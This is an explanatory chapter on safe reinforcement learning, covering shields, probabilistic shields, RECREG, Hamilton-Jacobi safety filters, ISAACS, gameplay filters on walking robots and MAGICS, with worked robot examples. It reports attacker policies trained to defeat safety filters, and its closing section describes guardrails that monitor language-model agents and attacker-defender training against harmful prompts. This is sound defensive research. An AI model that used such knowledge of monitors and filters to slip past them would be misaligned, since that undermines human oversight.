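A hard override needs a rule for when to apply it. DESTA, Recovery RL and SEditor learn this rule from experience, which includes some failures. A shield is a monitor that applies a rule computed before training from a model of the environment and a formal statement of what must never happen. Researchers first proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which respond continually to their inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to learning agents.

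### The safety game

Alshiekh and colleagues start with a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". In one of their examples, a 100-litre hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its inlet valve must stay in position for three seconds after opening or closing, to limit wear. An algorithm turns the rule into an automaton, a machine whose state records the relevant history (here, how recently the valve moved).

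They also need an abstraction of the environment, a coarse description of what can happen next, without probabilities. The tank's abstraction gives an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and an outflow of 0 to 1 litres per second at any time. It leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because the learner is meant to learn that.

Together, the rule and the abstraction define a two-player game. The environment picks any event that the abstraction permits, the agent picks an action, and the agent wins if the rule is never broken. The shield allows every action after which the agent can still guarantee a win. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the shield as the maximally permissive winning strategy.

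The tank's game has 602 states, but you can check the main results by hand. An open valve may let in 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The tank may lose 3 litres before a closed valve can reopen, so at low levels the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

A shield is therefore the solution of a game, as DESTA's safety policy is meant to be, but its opponent is the environment rather than the task policy, and the task reward isn't part of the game. Engineers solve the game once, and the solution works for any task policy, so the two can't keep adapting to each other as DESTA's learners did in the bridge example. The learner then faces an ordinary MDP that combines the environment and the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that algorithms that converge on MDPs still converge here,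 as long as the learner observes the shield's state and the shield's way of choosing replacement actions stays fixed.

### A shield computed by hand

Suppose the delivery robot moves between six states. Where an action has two possible results, the environment picks one.

| State | Actions and possible next states | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | go → Fork; wait → Depot | never |
| Fork | short route → Ramp; detour → Customer | never |
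| Ramp | roll → Bridge; brake → Ramp or Bridge | round 2 |
| Bridge | cross → Customer or Hazard; brake → Customer or Hazard | round 1 |
| Customer | return → Depot | never |
| Hazard | none | at the start |

Start by removing the failure states, then repeatedly remove every state from which the robot can't be sure of staying among the rest. With $F$ for the failure states,

$$W_0 = S \setminus F, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{ s \in W_k : \text{some action in } s \text{ leads only to states in } W_k \}.$$

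Hazard is removed first. Round 1 removes the bridge, because both of its actions may lead to Hazard. Round 2 removes the ramp, because rolling leads to the bridge and braking may fail to keep the robot off it. Round 3 removes nothing, so the three remaining states form the maximal safe set. The robot can stay among them forever by waiting at the depot, taking the detour at the fork and returning from the customer.

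The procedure removes only states from which the environment can force a failure. From the ramp, for example, the environment can do so in two moves whatever the robot does, and a similar argument covers every other removed state. The procedure always finishes because each round except the last removes at least one state.

The shield now only needs to block the short route at the fork, because blocking it at the ramp would be too late.

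This procedure resembles DESTA's value iteration, where danger also spread backwards one step per round, but it doesn't discount future harm. On the one-way road with an unavoidable hazard 300 steps ahead, DESTA's optimal safety policy let the robot enter. The shielding procedure removes the whole road, one state per round, and blocks the entrance.

### Before or after the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, so at the fork the robot can choose only the detour. A post-posed shield lets the learner propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This second kind also works with a finished policy that was trained without the shield. The learner can also submit a ranking of several actions instead of one. The shield then executes the first safe action in the ranking, and chooses one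 itself only if they are all unsafe.

They tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shields for the grids, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in most of the tests. In *Seaquest* the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance, but the shield used information from the simulator rather than the screen images the agent had to use.

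### The bridge under a strict shield and under a risk limit

In the bridge example, a strict shield forbids the short route, so the robot earns 6 and its risk is zero. The result would be the same even if the bridge had a reward of 1,000 or a hazard on only one crossing in a million. If every route had a tiny risk, the maximal safe set would be empty and no strict shield would exist.

A probabilistic shield allows some risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) assessed safety during learning with probabilistic model checking, which computes the chance of an event from a model. If the limit on the chance of a hazard is 5%, the shield still blocks the bridge, but at 20% it lets the robot cross and earn 10 at a risk of 10%. Like Recovery RL's threshold, the limit does not account for how bad the hazard is.

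The common way to set the limit compares each action with the safest one available. Let $q(s,a)$ be the lowest achievable chance of failure after action $a$, and $v(s)$ the lowest achievable from state $s$. A δ-shield, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1, allows the action if

$$\delta \cdot q(s,a) \le v(s).$$

For a skidding robot with $v(s) = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 0.6. At the fork, however, the detour makes $v(s) = 0$, so the shield blocks the bridge for every $\delta$ above 0. Although the rule is designed to be less strict, it allows no risk wherever a risk-free action exists. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) also tests an additive version, which limits how far the risk may exceed the minimum. As with SAILR's margin, small risks can then add up over many steps.

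A strict shield is both safe and maximally permissive, meaning that it never interferes with a policy that already obeys the safety rule. Heck and colleagues prove that when the risk limit is above zero, some environments have no shield with both properties.

The proof uses a small example that can be restated with bridges. Suppose traffic sends the robot to a north bridge or a south bridge with equal probability. Crossing either bridge carries a 10% risk, each has its own detour, and the overall risk limit is 5%. A policy that crosses only the north bridge has a 5% risk, as does one that crosses only the south bridge. To be maximally permissive, the shield must let both policies act freely. But it observes only which bridge the robot has reached, so it must then also allow a policy that crosses whichever bridge it reaches, which has a 10% risk.

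A shield therefore has to be built on an assumption about the branches it can't observe. In tests by Heck and colleagues, a shield built on the worst-case assumption allowed the same actions as a strict one, and a shield built on the best-case assumption blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and gave a weaker guarantee. They also propose choosing which branches to allow, for example by allowing crossings at the north bridge and never at the south. Such a shield is "saturated" when it can't allow any further policy without breaking the limit. They build safe shields that gradually approach saturation, using recorded histories and the actions taken in them. These shields were much more permissive than the alternatives, but they can need a very large number of records.

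### What the guarantee depends on

A shield's guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as its model allows. If the tank's inlet could deliver 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues makes this worse, because it treats any behaviour the abstraction rules out as a win for the agent, and from then on the shield permits everything. This is mathematically reasonable, since no strategy can guarantee anything in an unknown environment, but an engineer would probably want an alarm and a safe stop instead. The shield can even force the robot into a hazard that the model omits, such as ice on the detour.

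The model may safely include events that never happen, but the shield will then block more actions than it needs to. Including these extra events lets a coarse finite model protect a robot with infinitely many possible positions.

The shield also needs the right rules. A shield that keeps the robot away from the hazard will still let it park in front of a fire station if no rule forbids that.

The third requirement is a safe starting state. If the robot starts on the bridge, both of its actions may lead to the hazard, so a strict shield has no safe action to offer. It also can't select the less risky action, because it treats all risks above zero the same. In the earlier version of the example, braking on the bridge cut the risk from 10% to 4%, so a probabilistic shield could at least choose to brake.

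### Looking a few steps ahead

Nobody has a compact model of Atari games from which to compute a shield, but the emulator can serve as the model. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, built a shield that works during play. Before each move, it simulates every possible course of the game for a fixed number of steps. It then picks the action that the agent rates highest among those that can't lead to a violation within that time.

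They first wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and checked agents trained with several leading algorithms of the time. All the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 held for every agent. Those 4 were so easy that an agent acting at random satisfied them more than half the time. Some agents never lost a life but broke rules that need no planning, such as staying inside the playing area.

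The shield fixed all the "shallow" properties for every agent, meaning those where a safe way out always existed at most 10 frames before the violation. In *Assault*, for example, a player whose gun is about to overheat only has to stop firing. According to the full version of *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, looking three steps ahead was enough for the shallow properties. The shield also fixed some harder properties that agents already satisfied most of the time.

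A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can do little about dangers that develop slowly. In *Bowling*, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss. With 18 possible actions, there are 5,832 action sequences of three steps and about 1.9 million of five, so searching hundreds of frames ahead is infeasible. In the six-state example, the hazard is three steps from the fork, so a shield that looked two steps ahead would let the robot onto the ramp.

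*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaced the emulator with a learned model of the game. It trained a backup policy to minimise safety costs and used safety critics to estimate the danger beyond the last simulated step. This shield is no longer a rule computed in advance, and its guarantee depends on how accurate the learned model and critics are.

### RECREG: a shield with a learned backup

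RECREG combines the two approaches. From shielding it takes the formal rule and the automaton that tracks it, and from Recovery RL the idea of a learned policy that takes over. Goodall and Belardinelli train the backup policy with eventual discounting, which applies $\gamma$ only after a violation. Each step from then on costs 1, so the expected total is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\Pr[\text{the rule is ever broken}].$$

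At $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation that is certain to happen adds 100 to the total cost, whether it happens at step 3 or step 300, and a 10% chance of a violation adds 10. Minimising the total cost is therefore the same as minimising the probability of a violation.

Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the probability of ever breaking the rule if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the backup policy. At step $t$, RECREG executes the task policy's action if $\rho(s_t,a_t) < \varepsilon_t$, and the backup policy's action otherwise. Recovery RL's critic instead estimates the risk when the two policies act together, an approach Goodall and Belardinelli consider too conservative.

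Because RECREG's rating leaves out later risks from the task policy, small risks could still add up under a fixed threshold, as they did with SAILR. RECREG therefore gives each step a risk budget $\varepsilon_t$ and requires the budgets to add up to no more than the overall limit $\varepsilon$. How one divides the risk matters a lot. The table shows the route with twenty bridges, each with a 4% hazard and a detour around it, under an overall limit of 20%:

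| How the budget is set | Crossings allowed | Chance of a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| equal shares, 0.01 per bridge | 0 | 0% |
| shrinking shares $6\varepsilon/(\pi^2(t+1)^2)$: 0.122, 0.030, … | 1 | 4% |
| remaining budget, updated after each safe crossing | 5 | 18.5% |

The last method starts with the full 0.2. After each crossing, it subtracts the 4% risk just taken and divides by the 96% chance of having survived it. After five crossings, 0.019 is left, which is too little for a sixth. This method makes the best use of the limit here, but its thresholds add up to far more than 0.2, so the main safety theorem doesn't cover it.

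That theorem states that the combined policy breaks the rule with probability at most $\varepsilon$ if the backup policy alone would do so with probability below $\varepsilon$ from the start and the budgets add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The proof leaves out the risk that the backup policy takes before the shield first approves a task action. Suppose the limit is 10%, each of two steps has a budget of 5%, and leaving the depot has an unavoidable 9% risk. The shield rejects the task policy's first action, and the backup policy leaves the depot instead. At the second step, the task policy proposes a crossing with a 4% risk, which the shield approves because it is within the budget. The total risk is $1 - 0.91 \times 0.96$, or about 12.6%, which exceeds the limit. A correct bound is the backup policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the budgets. The theorem holds as stated if the backup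 policy starts with no risk.

### Three levels of prior knowledge

Computing $\rho$ is the hard part, and RECREG has three modes for it.

In the exact mode, the designer knows all the transition probabilities. The program computes the backup policy and the risks before training, as with a classical shield, and the safety guarantee applies from the first episode.

In the model-based mode, the agent estimates the probabilities by counting what happens after each action. It then checks the risk over the next $H$ steps, on the assumption that any danger shows up within that time. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that each check is reliable with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state on the order of

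$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \, \log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

times, where $\varepsilon'$ is the allowed error in the risk and $\delta$ the allowed chance that the estimated model is too inaccurate. One of their test environments has 400 states, and they used $H = 4$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.0005$. Even without the logarithm and the constant, that is about 26 billion tries per action and state. Nobody will run that many, so good results in this mode are evidence that it works in practice, not examples of the theorem at work.

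The model-free mode learns the risk directly from experience, without estimating transition probabilities. Its estimates converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This includes the dangerous actions, so the convergence guarantee does not make the agent safe during learning.

Another theorem is that the task policy converges to the best policy among those that use only permitted actions, because RECREG gives every rejected action a value of 0. In the bridge example with a 5% limit, the bridge has a value of 0 and the detour a value of 6, so the robot learns to propose the detour. Using 0 for rejected actions works only if rewards are never negative. In Media Streaming, one of the test tasks, every reward is 0 or −1, so a rejected action could look better than a permitted one.

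### Results

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the three modes on small environments with ten random seeds each. The table gives the average return, followed by the share of safe episodes, near the end of training.

| Task and safety target | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming, 0.96 | −21.4; 0.951 | −22.9; 0.985 | −21.7; 0.961 |
| Bridge Crossing, 0.95 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.997; 0.998 | 0.998; 0.998 |
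| Colour Bomb V2 (third rule), 0.99 | 26.3; 0.997 | 23.2; 0.996 | 26.5; 0.979 |
| Mini Pacman, 0.99 | 0.995; 0.997 | 0.063; 0.984 | 0.912; 0.894 |

In Media Streaming the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty, and in Bridge Crossing it walks across a slippery grid with lava. Mini Pacman, the largest of the four environments with 8,124 states, is the most informative. An agent that knew the transition probabilities almost always got the food and escaped the ghost. Without that knowledge, the model-based version was nearly safe enough but almost never got the food, while the model-free version usually got it but was caught in about one episode in ten. CPO was safe in 97.3% of episodes and had a return of 0.485. In this environment, knowing the transition probabilities made more difference than any other part of the method.

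RECREG's exact mode also had higher returns on all four tasks than ProbShield, another method that knows the transition probabilities. ProbShield divides the risk among the possible next states, which is more precise but gives the learner a much larger set of choices.

For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a neural model of its environment and trains inside it. In *Seaquest*, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Over five seeds, RECREG broke this rule on about 2.5 steps in 10,000, compared with 18 for plain DreamerV3, and scored slightly higher (2,700 against 2,440, a difference well within the noise). In Safety Gym, reducing violations also lowered the return. On the simplest navigation task, RECREG reduced violations from 5.6% to 0.5% of steps, and the return fell from 22.2 to 17.3.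 An earlier shielding method by the same researchers did about as well on this task.

These larger experiments used a fixed budget of 0.01 per step, which adds up to 10 over a 1,000-step episode in Safety Gym. With a total that large, the safety theorem guarantees nothing. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that choosing the budget freely gives up the formal guarantee.

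## Safety policies trained against a worst-case opponent

A shield treats the environment as an opponent, but computing one in advance requires a finite list of states, and a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Control engineers have a version of the same game for continuous states. The safety policy chooses the robot's action $u$, and an opponent chooses a disturbance $d$, such as a gust of wind, a push or an error in the robot's model of its own motors. The designer specifies which disturbances are possible. The next state is

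$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t).$$

The safety policy tries to avoid failure and the opponent tries to cause it, so the game is zero-sum. The task policy is not a player in this game. In the crossing example, the task policy was the safety policy's opponent in a zero-sum game, and as a result the safety policy braked a robot that was endangering nobody.

DESTA's safety policy learns a best response to one task policy and has to adapt whenever that policy changes. In the game against disturbances, the safety policy computes whether it could still prevent failure if it took over now. The result doesn't depend on what the task policy will do later, so a guarantee obtained this way covers any task policy, including one that is still learning.

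### The safety margin and the safety value

The safety margin $g(x)$ measures how far a state is from failure, for example as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is negative exactly in the failure states. The safety value is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if both players play as well as possible from now on:

$$V(x) = \max_{\pi^u}\, \min_{\pi^d}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, g(x_t),$$

where $\pi^u$ is the safety policy and $\pi^d$ the opponent's policy. The maximal safe set consists of the states with $V(x) \ge 0$. Computing this set for continuous states is the business of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the differential equation that $V$ satisfies in continuous time. In discrete time the equation is

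$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_u \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

This is called the Isaacs equation. The opponent moves second, after seeing the robot's action, which is a pessimistic assumption about the wind.

Suppose the delivery robot drives straight at a closed barrier in front of the bridge. In each one-second step, braking lowers the speed by 2 m/s before the robot moves, and gusts from behind can push a moving robot up to 1 metre further. The margin is the distance to the barrier.

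A robot braking from 6 m/s travels 4 metres in the first second and 2 in the second, then stops. Gusts add at most 2 metres, so the worst-case stopping distance is 8 metres. From 4 m/s it is 3 metres. At a distance of $x$ metres, the values are therefore $x - 8$ at 6 m/s and $x - 3$ at 4 m/s.

| Distance at 6 m/s | Worst value after keeping speed | Worst value after braking | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
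| 16 m | 1 | 8 | the robot may keep its speed |
| 14 m | −1 | 6 | it must brake |
| 8 m | −7 | 0 | last chance to brake |
| 7 m | −8 | −1 | the opponent can force a collision |

At 14 metres the robot still has plenty of room to stop, but another second at full speed could leave it 7 metres away, which is 1 metre too close. In still air it could brake as late as 6 metres away, so a safety policy designed for still air could let it get so close that gusts would carry it into the barrier.

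A safety filter is any process that checks each proposed action and changes it when needed to prevent failure (a shield is one kind). With the exact value function, the filter can let action $a$ through if

$$\min_d V\big(f(x,a,d)\big) \ge \varepsilon$$

and use the safety policy's action otherwise. The threshold $\varepsilon$ is 0 or slightly higher, to allow for numerical errors. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, write the rule as a test of the current state, $V(x) \ge \varepsilon$. At 14 metres the current value is 6, so with a small threshold this version would let the robot keep its speed and reach the 7-metre point. It would need a threshold of 7 to be safe at this speed. With steps of a tenth of a second, as in their experiments, a much smaller threshold can be enough.

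### The discounted safety Bellman equation

A learner that iterates the Isaacs equation from a bad starting guess can get stuck on a wrong answer, because the equation can have more than one solution. Suppose the margin is 1 everywhere, so the robot is never in danger. The right answer is $V = 1$, but $V = -5$ everywhere also satisfies the equation, since the smaller of 1 and −5 is −5. A learner that starts from $V = -5$ will therefore never correct it.

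Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, added a discount factor. Without a disturbance, their equation is

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big) \Big\}.$$

This makes the update a contraction, like DESTA's operator $T$, so repeated updates converge to the same solution from any starting guess. In the example with a margin of 1, that solution is 1. The factor $1-\gamma$ can be interpreted as the chance that the episode ends at the current step, in which case only the present margin counts. The value still tracks the smallest margin rather than a sum of costs, so spending many steps close to a wall isn't scored as a crash.

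Discounting brings back a problem that DESTA had on the one-way road, where a certain disaster looked acceptable because it was far away. Take the robot 7 metres from the barrier, with the worst gusts. Braking brings it to 2 metres and then 1 metre past the barrier. At $\gamma = 0.99$, working backwards gives a value of −0.97 at the 2-metre point and −0.89 at the 7-metre point, which is correctly negative. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the 2-metre point has a value of −0.7, and the 7-metre point has

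$$0.1 \times 7 + 0.9 \times (-0.7) = 0.07,$$

so a doomed state counts as safe. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the error disappears, but so does the contraction.

In a reach-avoid game, the robot must reach a target, such as standing still at a safe distance, without failing first. Discounting causes the opposite error here, making the values too pessimistic, because the undiscounted part of the update pushes them toward failure until the robot arrives. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that the robot can succeed from every state their discounted version accepts, and that this version accepts nearly all such states once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. These guarantees hold for the exact solution, so a neural network that approximates it can still be wrong.

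*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a running cost instead of the smallest margin, and proves that the solutions found by value iteration converge to the solution of a discounted Hamilton-Jacobi equation as the time step shrinks.

### Training both players: ISAACS

For a robot whose state has few dimensions, a computer can solve the Isaacs equation on a grid of states. The grid for a simulated race car with five dimensions (two for position, plus speed, heading and steering angle) had about 91 million values and used 0.7 GB. Five or six dimensions is about the limit, because every further dimension multiplies the number of values. A walking robot with 36 dimensions would need $10^{36}$ values, even with only ten points per dimension.

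ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety) replaces the grid with three neural networks: a safety policy, a disturbance policy and a safety critic. The critic estimates the worst-case margin, whereas Recovery RL's critic estimates expected cost or failure probability. The networks learn from simulated matches using SAC and a two-player version of the discounted equation. The critic takes up only 284 KB.

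Two policies that learn against each other can keep cycling through the same strategies, as in the bridge example. Hsu and colleagues use two methods to counter this. They update the disturbance policy more often than the safety policy, so that it can adapt to each new version of its opponent, consistent with its moving second in the game. They also keep a leaderboard of past policies and draw a disturbance policy from it at the start of each match, favouring those that have won most often. This keeps the safety policy from specialising against the latest disturbance policy. These methods help in practice but don't come with a proof of convergence.

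Judged against the grid solution, the trained critic wrongly rated states as safe at a rate of 1.4% and as unsafe at a rate of 20.4%. The trained safety policy lost from 10.4% of the states where a perfect policy would have won.

### Trusting a value or simulating the fallback

Since the networks make mistakes, it matters how a filter uses them at run time. A value-based filter overrides an action when the critic's estimate is too low. This is quick, but errors in the critic directly cause errors in the filter.

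A rollout-based filter simulates what would happen if the robot took the proposed action and the safety policy then took over. In the simplest kind, the learned disturbance policy chooses the disturbances in the simulation. If the safety policy is poor, the simulated robot fails and the filter is overcautious, intervening too early. A poor disturbance policy is more dangerous because it may cause the filter to intervene too late.

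For example, when the robot is at 14 metres, the filter simulates one second at full speed followed by braking. If the disturbance policy has learned to push by only half a metre per step, the simulated robot stops half a metre before the barrier and the filter allows the action. But the strongest gusts would carry the real robot 1 metre past the barrier.

Hsu and colleagues avoid relying on the learned opponent by checking every disturbance in the designer's set:

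1. Simulate the proposed action and then $H$ steps of the safety policy, with no disturbance.
2. Compute a tracking controller that steers the car back towards this path when something pushes it off.
3. Compute the set of all states the car could be in at each step, whatever the disturbances.
4. Allow the action only if none of these sets includes a failure and the controls stay within their limits.

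At 14 metres from the barrier, with braking as the fallback, the robot could be 7 to 8 metres away after one second, 2 to 4 metres away after two, and between 2 metres before the barrier and 1 metre past it after three. The last range includes a collision, so the filter rejects the action.

Once an action passes this check, the car provably stays safe for at least $H+1$ steps under every disturbance in the set. The guarantee becomes permanent if the check also requires the car to reach, within the horizon, a region where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

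| Filter | What it relies on | Guarantee | Safe runs in the car test |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign of the learned critic | the critic | none | 94% |
| learned critic, threshold 0.05 | the critic and a hand-tuned threshold | none | 100% |
| one simulated match | the learned disturbance policy | none | 99% |
| check of all disturbances, 50 steps | the model, the disturbance set and a bound on approximation error | yes | 100% |

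The car had to avoid obstacles on a straight road while the near-optimal opponent from the grid attacked it. Hsu and colleagues chose 395 starting states from which the task policy would fail but the trained safety policy could avoid failure, so a perfect filter could have scored 100%. The third and fourth rows differ by only 1 percentage point, and the hand-tuned critic matched the full check. However, the critic's threshold would need retuning for another car, which would involve some crashes.

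Step 3 uses a linear approximation of the car, and the theorem requires a bound on the approximation's error. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues instead enlarged the disturbance set by 5%. This is reasonable engineering, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the test unless 5% covers the largest possible error. The ISAACS experiments were also all in simulation.

### Gameplay filters on walking robots

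Checking every disturbance becomes too restrictive or too slow for complicated robots. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu et al., 2024) therefore returns to simulating a single match, this time for four-legged robots with 36 state dimensions and 12 motors. A robot fails if it falls, which means that any part other than a foot touches the ground.

The safety and disturbance policies train against each other in a reach-avoid game, in which the disturbance policy pushes the robot's body with up to 50 newtons of force. At run time, the filter simulates taking the proposed action and then following the safety policy, while the disturbance policy keeps pushing the robot. It allows the action only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling. If a simulation takes longer than one control step, the filter decides correspondingly less often.

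Requiring a stable stance makes short simulations safe to use. A one-second simulation from the 14-metre point would show no collision, so a filter that checks only for collisions would let the robot drive on, while one that requires the robot to have stopped would reject the action. In simulation, the reach-avoid filter kept every run safe even when it simulated only ten steps ahead, although it intervened more often than with a longer horizon. At short horizons, a filter that checked only for falls did worse than no filter.

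The researchers used a real Ghost Robotics S40 robot to compare the gameplay filter with a critic-based filter and with the task policy alone. In one test a person tugged at the robot, and in the other it crossed rough ground, which wasn't part of the training.

| | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a fall, tugging | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
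| Runs without a fall, rough ground | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to goal in safe runs, rough ground | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

With the gameplay filter, the weakest tug that toppled the robot peaked at 52.7 newtons, just above the training limit. With the critic filter, a tug of 40 newtons toppled it. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the comparison is rough because a person can't repeat exactly the same tugs.

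On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the filter was safe in 8 of 10 runs and failed only above twice the training limit. The manufacturer's walking controller was safe in 7 of 10. The difference is small for ten runs, but the filter was protecting a task policy that fell in every run without it.

Training against an opponent also worked better than training against random pushes. The safety policy trained with random pushes withstood at most 43 to 72 newtons, depending on the angle, compared with 100 to 150 for the one trained against the learned opponent. Random pushes rarely hit the robot at the worst moment from the worst direction, and the chance of this happening shrinks exponentially as the number of ways to disturb the robot grows. A policy that just stood still in a fixed pose withstood the most force, at 140 to 174 newtons.

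Nguyen and colleagues then trained a new attacker specifically against their filter and played 1,000 simulated games. The filter kept the robot on its feet in only 3% of them, compared with 84% to 89% under random disturbances. Some starting states may have been impossible for any policy to save, but the robot usually stayed up from the same states when the pushes were random. Littman's soccer player was also vulnerable to an opponent trained specifically against it.

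The gameplay filter therefore has no worst-case guarantee, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. They advise against relying on it alone in a system where a failure would be unacceptable.

### MAGICS: a convergence proof for the training

Much of the trouble comes from disturbance policies that never learn the worst attack. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tries to improve the training by treating it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and takes the followers' responses into account. The critic leads, followed by the safety policy and then the disturbance policy. The critic's gradient includes an estimate of how the two policies will react to its update, whereas ISAACS updates each network as though the others were fixed. The disturbance policy also learns faster than the safety policy by a fixed ratio.

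The three networks provably converge with probability 1 to a local minimax equilibrium if they start close enough to one, the ratio is large enough and the critic's learning rate shrinks faster than the policies'. This goes further than DESTA's theorems, which cover one learner against a fixed policy. But because the equilibrium is only local, a very different attack might still topple the robot, even though the disturbance policy can't improve by changing its network slightly. Nobody knows beforehand whether training starts close enough to an equilibrium for the proof to apply.

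With SAC, the exact critic update takes about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues used an approximation that takes 1.8 times as much, but the theorem doesn't account for the approximation's error.

In simulation, MAGICS outperformed ordinary adversarial training on the half-cheetah, the two-legged runner also used to test SAILR. Against the MAGICS disturbance, which tried to knock the runner over, the MAGICS controller earned a reward of 1,444 and the ordinary controller earned 990 when both were trained with SAC. With a simpler learning algorithm, the rewards were 972 and 361. The gain was much smaller on a pendulum with SAC, where MAGICS won 66.5% of games against the MAGICS disturbance and the ordinary controller won 61.25%.

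For the hardware test, Wang and colleagues trained MAGICS and ISAACS policies for the Go2 on pushes of up to 50 newtons and used both in value-based filters. A person then tugged the robot from different angles. With MAGICS, it stayed up for the full 25 seconds, even when the force peaked above 120 newtons. With ISAACS, it fell at a lower peak force. The result is encouraging, but the tugs varied and the test did not measure a failure rate.

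Other systems have since used MAGICS as a component, including the filter for robots that compete against each other in *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains a safety filter against a disturbance policy inside a world model, which is a learned simulator. The disturbance policy could exploit errors in the simulator, so the program ends a simulated run when it strays too far from the training data.

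### An adversary to stay away from

In *SAAC* (Flet-Berliac and Basu, 2022), the adversary is a second policy for the same task that learns to seek risk. It does not disturb the agent directly. Instead, the agent pursues reward and earns a bonus for behaving differently from the adversary. The game is not zero-sum, and no safety policy takes control at run time.

In the bridge example, the adversary would learn to cross the bridge. The agent would take the detour if the bonus for differing from the adversary exceeded the 4 in reward it would lose. If crossing earned a reward of 1,000, the agent would probably cross anyway. An agent can also differ from a risky policy without being safe. If there were two equally dangerous bridges and the adversary always used the northern one, the agent could collect its bonus by crossing the southern one. An adversary that chose between the bridges at random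 would better discourage the agent from using either.

### Is worst-case play too cautious?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that preparing for the worst at every moment need not stop a robot from getting things done, because a worst-case requirement is only as strict as the set of disturbances the designer chooses. Engineers certify a lift for every load up to its limit, not just 95% of them, and lifts are still useful. If the gusts at the barrier can add only half a metre per step, the worst-case stopping distance falls from 8 metres to 7.

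Oh and colleagues reply by proving that if a task policy learns to perform optimally behind a perfect filter, it does as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter replaces every action that could take the system out of the maximal safe set and changes no others.

That answers part of the objection. If the designer includes the bridge's hazard among the possible disturbances, the best policy that never fails takes the detour, as it did under the strict shield. Somebody willing to accept the risk of the bridge still gives up 4 in reward. By the theorem, the filter doesn't reduce the reward any further than requiring zero failures already does.

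Real filters can also hinder the task. Nguyen and colleagues note that the full check in ISAACS overrode the task policy about five times as often as the exact grid-based filter. Their own filter avoids that check, but on rough ground the robot still took two and a half times as long to reach its goal as in the unfiltered runs that ended safely. Half of the unfiltered runs ended in a fall, so most owners would accept the delay there, though they might not on flat pavement.

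### Recovery policies for language-model agents

Language models usually refuse harmful requests, but refusal may not be enough to make an agent that acts in the world safe. A moving car can still crash if the agent driving it declines to continue. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the control theory of safety filters to such agents. Its guardrail monitors the agent's proposed actions and replaces risky ones with safe alternatives, using a policy trained by safety-focused reinforcement learning. The tests included simulated driving and online commerce.

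*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a training method closer to that of ISAACS. An attacker model and a defender model play a non-zero-sum game and train together by reinforcement learning, each adapting to the other, with rewards based on comparisons between pairs of responses. The paper's purpose is further from that of ISAACS, because the training produces a defender that handles harmful prompts better rather than a second policy that takes over from the first.

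A worst-case guarantee for such agents would need the same three things as one for the car: a margin that is negative exactly when something has gone wrong, a model of what each action leads to, and a stated set of disturbances. A designer can measure the car's distance to a barrier and assume a limit on the wind, but it is much harder to list every user message and web page that a shopping agent might encounter.

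## Constrained Markov decision processes compared with intervention

When nobody can list the disturbances that might cause a failure, a designer can instead limit the average harm, as in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A single policy is then trained to maximize reward while keeping average harm within the limit $d$, and no second policy monitors it or takes control.

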